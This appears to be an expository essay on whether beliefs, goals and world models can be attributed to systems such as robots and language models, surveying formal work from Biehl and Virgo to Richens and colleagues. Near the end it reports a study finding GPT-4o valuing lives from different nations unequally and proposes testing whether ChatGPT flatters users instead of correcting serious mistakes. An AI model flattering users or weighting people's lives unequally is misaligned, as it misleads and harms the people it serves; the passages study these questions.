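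ψ(*h*′ | *m*′) = Pr(*h*′ and *i* | *m*) / Pr(*i* | *m*)

where *i* is the input, *h*′ is a possible new hidden state, ψ(*h*′ | *m*′) is the credence in *h*′ that the map assigns to *m*′, and the probabilities on the right come from the model and the belief assigned to *m*.

For example, suppose a machine contains only a counter. It starts at 0, goes up by one when the sensor reads "open" and goes down by one when it reads "closed". In the calculation above, each "open" reading multiplied the odds that the door is open by 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2), and a "closed" reading divides them by 4. So we can map the count *n* to odds of 4<sup>*n*</sup> to 1. A count of 0 stands for a credence of 0.5, a count of 1 for 0.8, and a count of 2 for 16/17, or about 0.94. Every change in the count matches an update by Bayes' rule, so the machine passes Biehl and Virgo's test. A counter that cannot go above 2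 fails under this map, because a third "open" reading should raise the credence to 64/65 and the machine has no state for that. The test requires exact updating, so it also excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule.

Biehl and Virgo add a goal, because beliefs alone don't make an agent. They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem made up of hidden states, actions, sensor readings and rewards, in which later rewards count for less. A machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if its beliefs are consistent in the sense above and, in each of its states, it takes the action that maximises expected reward given the belief assigned to that state.

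Suppose our counting robot waits until the count reaches 2, then drives forward and stops for good. Getting through the door earns 1 point, hitting a closed door loses 4, and each extra reading reduces the value of any later outcome by a fifth. After one "open" reading, driving is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average, so it is better to wait. After two, driving is worth about 0.71 and waiting for more readings about 0.65, so it is better to drive. The robot does the best thing in every state, so it passes the full test. Biehl and Virgo constructed a more complex example from a problem that Edward Sondik had solved in the 1970s. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, read as a credence, and its action switches when the number reaches 0.1188.

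Biehl and Virgo require a system's beliefs to be consistent, but not necessarily correct. The hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation and need not correspond to anything in the real world. The free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, instead derives a system's beliefs from its actual environment. Requiring only consistency is reasonable because a robot moved to another building can still reason consistently about the old one. But it makes the test very easy to pass. For example, if the attributed model rules out a certain input, the test places no condition on what the machine does after receiving it.

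The test allows many mappings from the robot's count to its credence. We can equally well say that the robot takes its sensor to be right 90 per cent of the time, and map a count of *n* to odds of 9<sup>*n*</sup> to 1. One "open" reading then gives a credence of 0.9. We can also change the starting credence. The logarithm of the odds is a constant plus another constant times the count, and the test leaves both constants open, much as the zero point and the size of a degree differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can even say that the robot takes its sensor to be pure noise. Its credence then stays at 0.5 whatever the readings, which is consistent with Bayes' rule because noise is no evidence. Any machine, even a washing machine, passes the first part of the test in this way.

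### Formalising the intentional stance

Biehl and Virgo examine a system's internal workings, but Dennett's intentional stance needs only its behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical version of the stance in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, though they don't claim to capture everything Dennett meant. They ask what it means to treat a system, such as a thermostat, as if it were an agent, and take no position on whether it really is one.

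They represent a system by its policy, a rule giving the probability of each action for every history of inputs and earlier actions. An observer who has the policy knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, including ones that will never occur. After each exchange of an action and an input, the remainder of the policy is a new policy for the system's future.

They represent the attributed beliefs and goal together by what they call a teleo-environment. This is an imaginary environment that takes in the system's actions, returns sensor readings, and produces at each step a signal for success or no success, which the system can't see. The system's attributed goal is to make success happen at least once, so a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy makes that more likely. A teleo-environment is a permissible attribution for a system if the system's policy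 is optimal for it. We can then say without contradiction that the system believes it is in that environment and is trying to succeed there.

A permissible attribution should still make sense after the system has acted and received new information. McGregor and colleagues prove that it does, provided that we update the attributed belief in a slightly unusual way. We must take into account the system's actions and sensor readings, and also assume that the system has not yet succeeded, even though it doesn't know this and the assumption may be false.

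They explain why with an example of a system whose goal is to succeed at least once. On the first step, it either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell the two apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. If we update the attributed belief on the sensor readings alone, it gives X a probability of 0.9, and a system that wanted to succeed from now on would choose A. But this system should always choose B, because it has already succeeded if it is in X, so its action matters only if it is in Y. If each action is certain to work in its own environment, choosing B raises the probability of at least one success from 0.9 to 1.

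People reason like this too. A stranded hiker who has sent a distress message that probably got through might still light a fire, because the fire matters only if the message was lost. In the example with X and Y, updating on the absence of success rules out X and leaves a belief that the system is in Y, for which B is the optimal action. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", because the system's goal affects how its attributed belief changes.

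They also show that we can avoid it by describing the task differently. We change the teleo-environment so that success can occur only once, which leaves every policy's chance of success unchanged. Ordinary Bayesian updating then works. The system has a credence of 0.9 that it is in X, where nothing it does can help, and it chooses B because of the remaining 0.1.

The first description thus gives the system a credence of 0 in X, and the second gives it a credence of 0.9. Both attributions are permissible, fit exactly the same behaviour, and agree on how likely each policy is to succeed. A person could tell us which was closer to her own thinking, but the system's policy doesn't contain that information.

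### Every system has a permissible attribution

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one permissible attribution, so having one does not distinguish agents from other systems. In an environment where success is impossible whatever the system does, no policy does better than any other, so every policy is optimal. This environment is therefore a permissible attribution for a person, a chess computer and a stone.

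We can't predict what a system will do from that attribution. We could predict every action from the attributed beliefs and goal if the system's policy were the *only* optimal one for the teleo-environment. McGregor and colleagues say that such an attribution specifies the behaviour, and they prove that a behaviour can be specified exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that the history so far always fixes the next action.

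The proof has two parts. First, suppose that a system acts at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide between left and right. Its chance of success is the average of the chances of a system that goes left and one that goes right. This average can equal the best possible chance only if both of those systems achieve it, so the random policy is never the only optimal one. Now suppose that a system is deterministic. We can always construct an environment that gives it some chance of success as long as it follows its policy, and none once it deviates. Its policy is then the only optimal one for that environment.

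This covers far too much. A stone lies still whatever happens to it, which is a deterministic policy, so we can say that it wants to succeed and believes that moving would ruin its chances. The same construction works for Block's look-up table and for a thermostat. Whether a language model has beliefs would also depend on how its software picks tokens, which would be odd. If the software always picks the most probable token, there is an attribution that specifies the model's behaviour, but if it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, there is none.

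So consistency alone doesn't distinguish systems that have beliefs from those that don't. More data about behaviour wouldn't help, because the observer in this framework already has the complete policy. Knowing the mechanism isn't enough either, since Biehl and Virgo's observer knows it and can still attribute a belief that never changes. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the companion paper with the full proofs, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished even in principle by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. The result resembles Hilary Putnam's argument that any physical object can be described as running any program.

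One response to this problem is to accept that having a mind is relative to a theory. Doyle (1982), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, had already defined minds as realisations of psychological theories and concluded that they are not natural objects. Velocity is also relative, to a frame of reference, but physicists can convert the velocity in one frame into the velocity in another. Similarly, in classical decision theory, if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain conditions, we can represent them by numerical utilities, and a simple formula converts any such representation into any other. McGregor and colleagues point out that there seems to be no such formula for teleo-environments, several of which can specify the same behaviour and yet be "of very different character".

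They acknowledge that their framework leaves out an essential part of Dennett's view, namely that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. The framework determines which attributions are permissible but doesn't rank them, so the stone's fear of moving is as acceptable as a chess computer's goal of winning. They doubt that anyone would ever find it useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must do exactly what it does.

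The three definitions also can't distinguish between beliefs that are true in exactly the same situations. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of this number is 49. A teleo-environment describes only situations, so it can't represent one belief without the other. Knowledge as correlation has the same problem, as the example of the 600-digit number showed, and so does a probability distribution over hidden states. None of the three can explain why a child who has counted the biscuits says "seven" at once but needs a minute to work out the square, or gets it wrong. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining such delays and errors would require a good deal of extra mathematics, because they depend on the form in which a system holds its information.

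### Ruling out the trivial attributions

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple attributions, in the spirit of Dennett's argument about pictures made of dots. Imagine a robot that moves around a floor of 100 squares and always heads for its charger. Listing which of four directions it takes from each square requires two bits per square, or 200 bits in total. If we say that it wants to reach the charger and knows where it is, we need only seven bits to name the charger's square, plus some general rules about floors and shortest routes that also apply to other robots. The trivial attribution, in which the robot believes it will fail unless it makes exactly the moves it makes, has to list those moves, so it also requires 200 bits. The attribution in which success is impossible is very short, but it doesn't explain any of the moves, so we must add the 200 bits as exceptions.

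Simplicity also gives a sensible result for the thermostat, because "on when a degree too cold, off when a degree too warm" is already about as short as a description can be, and mentioning beliefs and goals doesn't shorten it. However, the length of a description depends on the language we write it in, which rarely matters for complex systems but can change the result for simple ones. A mechanical description may also be as short as the one that mentions goals. If the robot merely moves towards a radio signal from the charger, that rule covers everything it does, and we would need Bennett's kind of experiment, such as blocking the signal, to find out whether the robot can reach the charger by other means.

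McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, doing the best one can with limited memory or computing power. Their framework represents this by comparing a policy only with others in a restricted class, such as those that need no memory. This changes which behaviours an attribution can specify, as a well-known puzzle shows. An absent-minded driver must take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses his turning. If he exits with probability *p* each time, he succeeds with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*, which is highest when *p* is one half. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy without memory, so here an attribution does specify a random behaviour.

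The puzzle also shows that when an agent has no memory, we lose the guarantee that attributions survive updating. Once the driver has passed the first exit, his updated task is to take the next one, and the best policy for that is to exit for certain. But he still tosses a coin, because he has no memory with which to update, so the updated attribution no longer fits him. That guarantee holds if the class of policies is "closed under splicing", meaning that for any two policies in it, the class also contains one that follows the first until a particular history occurs and then switches to the second. The class of policies without memory doesn't satisfy this condition, since switching would require remembering the history.

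Bounded resources could also help with the biscuits, because a system with little time may have an answer ready for one question but not for an equivalent one. But restricting the class of policies works only if something other than the system's behaviour determines the class. Otherwise we could choose a class that contains only the stone's policy, and the stone would be optimal for every task. Setting the limits independently is easier for AI systems, because engineers know how much memory a system has and how much computation it can do before it acts, whereas psychologists have to estimate such limits for people.

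We can also judge attributions by how much they improve our predictions. Biehl and Virgo take this to be Dennett's criterion and contrast it with their test of consistency. The trivial attributions do very badly by it. We have to know that the stone will lie still before we can attribute to it the belief that it must, and an attribution built from a system's past behaviour does not help us predict its response to a new input. Smolin and Wilder applied this standard by testing their predictions on answers they had held back.

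Predictive gain, unlike consistency, depends on the observer. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the observer already knows the system's complete policy, so no attribution can improve its predictions. Measuring predictive gain also requires an alternative description for comparison. Biehl and Virgo refer to a method published in 2018 by Laurent Orseau and two colleagues, which uses Bayes' rule to judge whether a system's behaviour better fits a class of agents or a class of mere devices. McGregor and colleagues object that this assumes we can already define the two classes. If the classes are broad enough, every deterministic behaviour belongs to both, and the result then depends on the prior probability we gave each class.

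Together, the three remedies would rule out attributing beliefs to the stone. For practical purposes, predictive gain seems the best of them, because it is the only one that requires an attribution to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Simplicity helps to explain why some attributions predict well, since a short description that fits many past cases is less likely to have been made up to fit them. Information about a system's resources narrows down which attributions to try.

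They would not settle what the counting robot believes. Suppose we now say that it takes its sensor to be right 90 per cent of the time and loses 9 points for hitting a closed door, instead of 80 per cent and 4 points. Waiting for a count of 2 and then driving is still optimal. The two attributions are equally short, require the same memory, and predict the same moves in every situation. But after one "open" reading, the robot's credence that the door is open is 0.9 under the new attribution and 0.8 under the old one.

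## Can a system's goals be measured separately from its beliefs?

The counting robot's moves fit two attributions of beliefs and goals because a heavier penalty for hitting a closed door offsets more trust in the sensor. The same trade-off arises with people, whose choices depend both on how likely they think an outcome is and on how much they care about it. Decision theorists have tried to separate the two since the 1920s.

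### Reading credences from choices

If someone pays up to 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if a proposition is true, her credence in that proposition is 0.75 only if an extra cent is always worth the same to her. The philosopher Frank Ramsey avoided this assumption in *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926). He started with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose Anna would like an ice cream but doesn't mind whether she wins it on heads or on tails. Her credence in heads is then one half. If she values a slice of cake and this gamble equally, and getting nothing is worth zero to her, the cake is worth half as much to her as the ice cream.

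More gambles of this kind place other outcomes on the same scale. Suppose an ice cream is worth 10 and a biscuit 3. If Anna is indifferent between a biscuit for certain and a voucher that gets her an ice cream only if it rains, her credence in rain is 3/10.

Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He considered preferences between acts, where an act settles what the person gets in every possible state of the world. Leaving out a technical condition, he assumed the following:

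- The person can compare any two acts, and her preferences never go round in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some state, her choice between them doesn't depend on what that outcome is.
- If she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it in every state.
- If she would rather bet on rain than on heads for one prize, she would do so for any other prize worth having.
- She isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and the states divide so finely that changing an outcome in a small enough part of them never reverses a preference.

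An agent that satisfies these assumptions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, with exactly one set of probabilities and a utility scale on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder suggests that we can call these probabilities the agent's beliefs.

However, the probabilities are unique only if we insist that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage's assumptions guarantee that Anna prefers ice cream to a biscuit in rain and in sunshine alike. They don't guarantee that she enjoys ice cream as much in the rain. Suppose we raise her credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.6, multiply all her utilities in the rain by 0.5, and multiply all her utilities in dry weather by 1.75:

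| Anna's option | Credence in rain 0.3 | Credence in rain 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream only if it rains | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Ice cream only if it stays dry | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.4 × 17.5 = 7 |
| A biscuit either way | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 3 | 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 5.25 = 3 |

Suppose Anna's choices fit a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in dry weather. If we change these credences to 0.6 and 0.4, we can compensate by multiplying her utilities by 0.5 in rain and by 1.75 in dry weather. The expected utility of every act she could choose stays the same, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7. Her choices therefore fit both the view that she thinks it will probably stay dry and the view that she expects rain but enjoys everything three and a half times as much in dry weather. We could give her any other credence between 0 and 1 and compensate in the same way.

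Ramsey's own prizes were whole ways the world might go, including the weather. If Anna could choose between rainy days and dry days as well as between treats, her choices would show how much more she enjoys ice cream in the sun. But an experimenter can't let her choose the weather, except by asking her to imagine it. McGregor and colleagues don't try to separate goals from beliefs, since a teleo-environment contains both the goal and the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in.

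### Goals and mistakes

Savage's theorem applies only to coherent choosers, but people and machines make mistakes. This adds another ambiguity, because a strange choice may come from a strange goal or from bad planning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows an agent's environment and complete policy. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills and biases.

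"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. For example, a robot that always heads for its charger may want to reach it and plan well, or it may want to stay away and always pick the worst move for that purpose. It may also want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or want only to make the exact moves it makes.

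Simplicity may not identify this robot's goal, even though naming the charger's square takes 7 bits and listing all the robot's moves takes 200. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so on this measure wanting to avoid the charger is about as simple as wanting to reach it. Saying that the robot wants nothing and follows a fixed routine is at least as simple, because the shortest program for its moves probably works out routes to the charger, and that same program can describe the routine. This part of the argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined exactly.

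The ambiguity matters in practice for a machine meant to learn what a person wants and then help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the machine relies on behaviour alone, it can't rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible. More observation doesn't help, because their result already assumes complete knowledge of what the person would do. They conclude that the machine also needs assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

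We can avoid the problem with some machines by looking inside them. A chess program stores the value of a queen in one place and the procedure for searching through moves in another, so a programmer can read both. A trained neural network has no parts labelled "reward" and "planner". Researchers who want to measure its goals from outside therefore have to say how a system with a goal would behave.

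### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting the same behaviour. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent. If the two kinds start out equally likely, this is

Pr(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

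where each *M* is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the descriptions of that kind.

They illustrate this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as an agent, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best move towards it. Modelled as a device, it reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. These two inputs have 24 combinations, so there are about 10<sup>14</sup> possible deterministic sets of reflexes.

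Suppose the triangle makes ten moves to the right across open floor, each of them the only best move towards the red balloon. By their formulas, and ignoring the other balloons, *M*<sub>agent</sub> is 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. The 1/4 is the prior probability that the red balloon is the goal, and the 1/11 allows for an unknown rate of mistakes. *M*<sub>device</sub> is 1/286, because the reflex "keep going" also fits all ten moves. The probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.87. Suppose instead that the only shortest route goes two squares right, two up, two right, two up and two right, with open floor ahead at every turn. Simple reflexes fit this route badly, so *M*<sub>device</sub> falls to about 1/265,000 and the probability of an agent rises above 0.999.

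This matches common sense in more familiar cases. A falling stone's path is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a desire to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain the shape of the path. By contrast, the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo could play at a high level without any search, and "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

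But the method measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than a particular set of alternatives does, so a richer set of reflexes would make the triangle look more like a device. The method also takes the agent's beliefs about its environment as given, or as learned by Bayes' rule from a given starting point.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections. First, if a system makes only one yes-or-no decision, the description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. Second, someone who looks only at what a system actually does may mistake an accident for a purpose. For example, a rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

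### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They describe a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

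0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese starts going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays put and the ice changes so that it usually slips. If the experimenter changes something that doesn't affect its chance of getting the cheese, it has no reason to adapt.

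Bennett's leopard experiment works in a similar way. Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure that distinguishes ordinary variables, such as where the mouse ends up, from the mechanisms that control them, such as how slippery the ice is. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others change as a result. Under certain assumptions, an algorithm can use these results to identify which variables are decisions and which outcomes the decisions serve.

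This comes closer to measuring a goal, because it shows which outcome the behaviour depends on. It separates goals from beliefs by making sure that the mouse knows about each change. If the mouse doesn't respond, either it doesn't care about cheese or it hasn't noticed the change, and the experimenter needs other evidence to tell which. The experiment also doesn't defeat Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A mouse that reliably ran away from the cheese would adapt to the changes too, and we would have to assume that the mouse is somewhat competent before concluding that it dislikes cheese.

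The definition oddly excludes many systems that no longer learn. An existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that for most systems trained by rewards, the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. A language model is harder to classify. Its weights are also fixed, but if a user says in the prompt that two buttons have swapped functions, it may press the other one.

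### A score for goal-directedness

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time seems less directed at it than one that always does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a number for this, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a chosen utility function *U*, they first find the most random policy that achieves each possible level of average utility. These policies represent systems that pursue *U* with more or less skill and have no other habits. The score depends on how well the best of them predicts the actual policy π, compared with guessing:

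MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log π′(*D* | information) − log(1/*n*<sub>*D*</sub>) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over those most random policies, and *D* ranges over the system's decisions. Each decision *D* has *n*<sub>*D*</sub> options. "Information" is whatever the system can take into account, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average when the system follows its actual policy, π.

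For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50, using natural logarithms. Predicting each side with probability 0.5 gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

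MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale, and that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, since a longer task can provide more evidence of a goal. Comparing a chess program's score directly with a thermostat's is therefore misleading.

The MEG score doesn't show why behaviour does or doesn't fit a goal. A hungry mouse that can't see or smell the cheese, and so has to guess where it is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such behaviour could be given a negative score, though this still wouldn't distinguish a mouse that hates cheese from one that has learned the wrong smell. They also extend the measure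 to cases where the goal is unknown, by searching a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. If that class includes a reward for making exactly the moves the system makes, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. MEG is therefore a well-defined measure of how well a given goal predicts behaviour, but researchers have to supply the candidate goals.

### Utilities in language models

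A language model can answer thousands of questions about imaginary outcomes, including choices that no experimenter could offer in reality. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They presented pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

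They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Pr(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

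If a model chose between outcomes by tossing a coin, a quarter of the sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues found that fewer than one in a hundred did so for the largest models. As models grew, the fitted utilities also predicted choices better, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

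The answers fit a single ranking surprisingly well. But any consistent way of sorting outcomes would pass the test for circular preferences, including sorting them by how warmly people write about them. The open questions are better evidence of a goal because the model has to produce the option itself, though its answers are still only words. To meet Kenton and colleagues' criterion, a model that values hard work as a means to promotion would have to value it less after learning that hard work makes promotion less likely.

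The finding that attracted the most concern was a set of "exchange rates" between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving *N* people from a given group by the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*, and calculated how many people from one group the model would trade for one from another. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such ratios can exaggerate small differences in utility. If *a* is 0.2 for both groups, a difference of 0.46 in *b* is enough to produce a ratio of ten, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. Beliefs can also affect the answers, because the researchers described the options as observations and asked about the state of the world they imply. A model could prefer one rescue to another because of what it infers about the circumstances, rather than because it values the people differently.

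Researchers disagree about how much the answers depend on wording. When models had no clear preference, they often chose the same letter whichever order the options came in. GPT-4o favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities predict better. But averaging would also help if a bias towards one letter outweighed a weak preference. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the same researchers found that the utilities stayed strongly correlated across seven languages, spelling mistakes, rephrased questions, different option labels and long passages of computer code. But when outcomes are as far apart as a kayak and an asteroid strike, the correlation can stay high even if many close comparisons change, and exchange rates may depend on those comparisons.

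Assigning a model a persona makes a much larger difference. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. So the fitted utilities can be attributed at most to a model in a particular persona.

### What does ChatGPT want?

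Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take up this question in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*. For an interpretationist, ChatGPT wants to be helpful if this desire, together with suitable beliefs, makes the best sense of everything it does. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, it relies on the pattern in the system's behaviour as a whole, so a high score for one goal on one set of questions isn't enough. But an interpretationist doesn't need to find a separate inner state for the desire, and can accept that beliefs and desires are attributed together. If two combinations of beliefs and desires fit all the behaviour equally well, as with Anna and the rain, Dennett and Davidson would accept that neither has to be the right one.

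Someone who thinks desires are internal states will want to look for them in the network. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report an argument by Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to their internals. Friedman and Duede doubt that such access is either necessary or sufficient. They discuss typical features of desire that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have applied to language models. A system that desires an outcome tends to do what it believes will bring that outcome about, to take pleasure when the outcome seems to be coming about, and to notice information that bears on it. Pleasure is hard to test in a machine. We can test the other two tendencies by changing the system's situation and watching what it does, but the tendency to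 act also depends on what the system believes, so we can't test for the desire alone.

We can choose situations in which different desires would lead to different actions, given the same beliefs. Suppose we want to know whether ChatGPT aims to help its users or to please them. Both aims usually lead to the same answer, but not when a user has made a serious mistake and has said that he hates being corrected. If ChatGPT corrects the user in many such cases, that is evidence that it aims to help. The experiment assumes that ChatGPT can predict how each answer would affect the user. Otherwise, a flattering reply might show only that it failed to foresee the harm.

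## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

To test whether ChatGPT wants to help its users, we had to assume that it can predict how they will react to an answer. Some theorists argue that any system good enough at achieving goals must be able to make such predictions. They say it must have a world model, meaning information from which we could compute how its environment changes and responds to actions. If they are right, we can infer that a system has something close to beliefs from its competence alone.

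### The good regulator

Conant and Ashby (1970) give an early version of the argument in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They consider a regulator that responds to outside events, as a heating system responds to changes in the weather. The event and the response together determine an outcome, such as the temperature of a room. The regulator succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible.

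Suppose a regulator sometimes sets the heating to high on frosty days and sometimes to low, producing different room temperatures. The temperature would vary less if the regulator always used the setting that produces the more common temperature. So in the best regulator, every response to a given event leads to the same outcome, and the simplest such regulator always gives the same response to the same event. Its responses are then a function of the events, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

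However, a function can have the same value for every input. For example, a window keeps out draughts best by staying shut whichever way the wind blows, so the shut window counts as a model of the wind, though nobody could learn anything about the wind from it. Conant and Ashby themselves observed that "model" has so many possible definitions that one could make almost any such claim true by choosing a suitable one.

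### Asking an agent to choose between goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise the same objection and prove a stronger result. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions to choose from, and fixed probabilities determine which state follows each action. They define a world model as a list of these probabilities, possibly with small errors.

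The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. We can combine these into sequences, and a goal can allow a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine step by step or finding an engineer and alerting her. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

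For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 0.6 and δ is 0.1, the agent's chance must be at least 0.54. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

Suppose we want to know how often a robot's push opens a stiff door, which a spring then closes again. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives. If its first action is to push, it succeeds if *at most* *k* of its next ten pushes open the door. If its first action is to wait, it succeeds if *more than* *k* of them do. The first action has no other purpose, so it tells us which alternative the robot has chosen. We then repeat the question with different values of *k*. If a push really opens the door 70 per cent of the time, a perfect robot chooses as follows:

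| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Wait |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Wait |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Push |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Push |

The robot switches at *k* = 7. The procedure subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the number of pushes, giving an estimate of 0.65. A robot that guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

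Longer goals give more accurate estimates. With *m* attempts, which make a goal of depth 2*m* + 1, the robot's choices determine the true probability *p* with an error of at most

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*m*(1 − δ)) )

For our door and a perfect robot, this is about 0.14 with ten pushes and 0.014 with a thousand. Even a robot that guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible chance of success would reveal the probability to within 0.05 if it could handle goals with a thousand pushes. But the agent needn't know much about rare events. If the door jams once in 10,000 pushes, a robot can be good at ten-push goals without having learned that it jams.

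The result is less surprising given that succeeding at these goals amounts to betting well on how often the door opens. In reply, Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and they expect that many other sets would also work. Still, the theorem does not apply to an agent that is good at only one thing, such as a robot that always finds its charger but may have learned nothing about the door.

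A short-sighted agent also doesn't need a model of its world. If the goal is to have the door open at the next step, pushing is the best action whether it works 70 per cent of the time or 7 per cent, as long as waiting is no better. Richens and colleagues prove that perfect performance on such goals places no limits on the transition probabilities.

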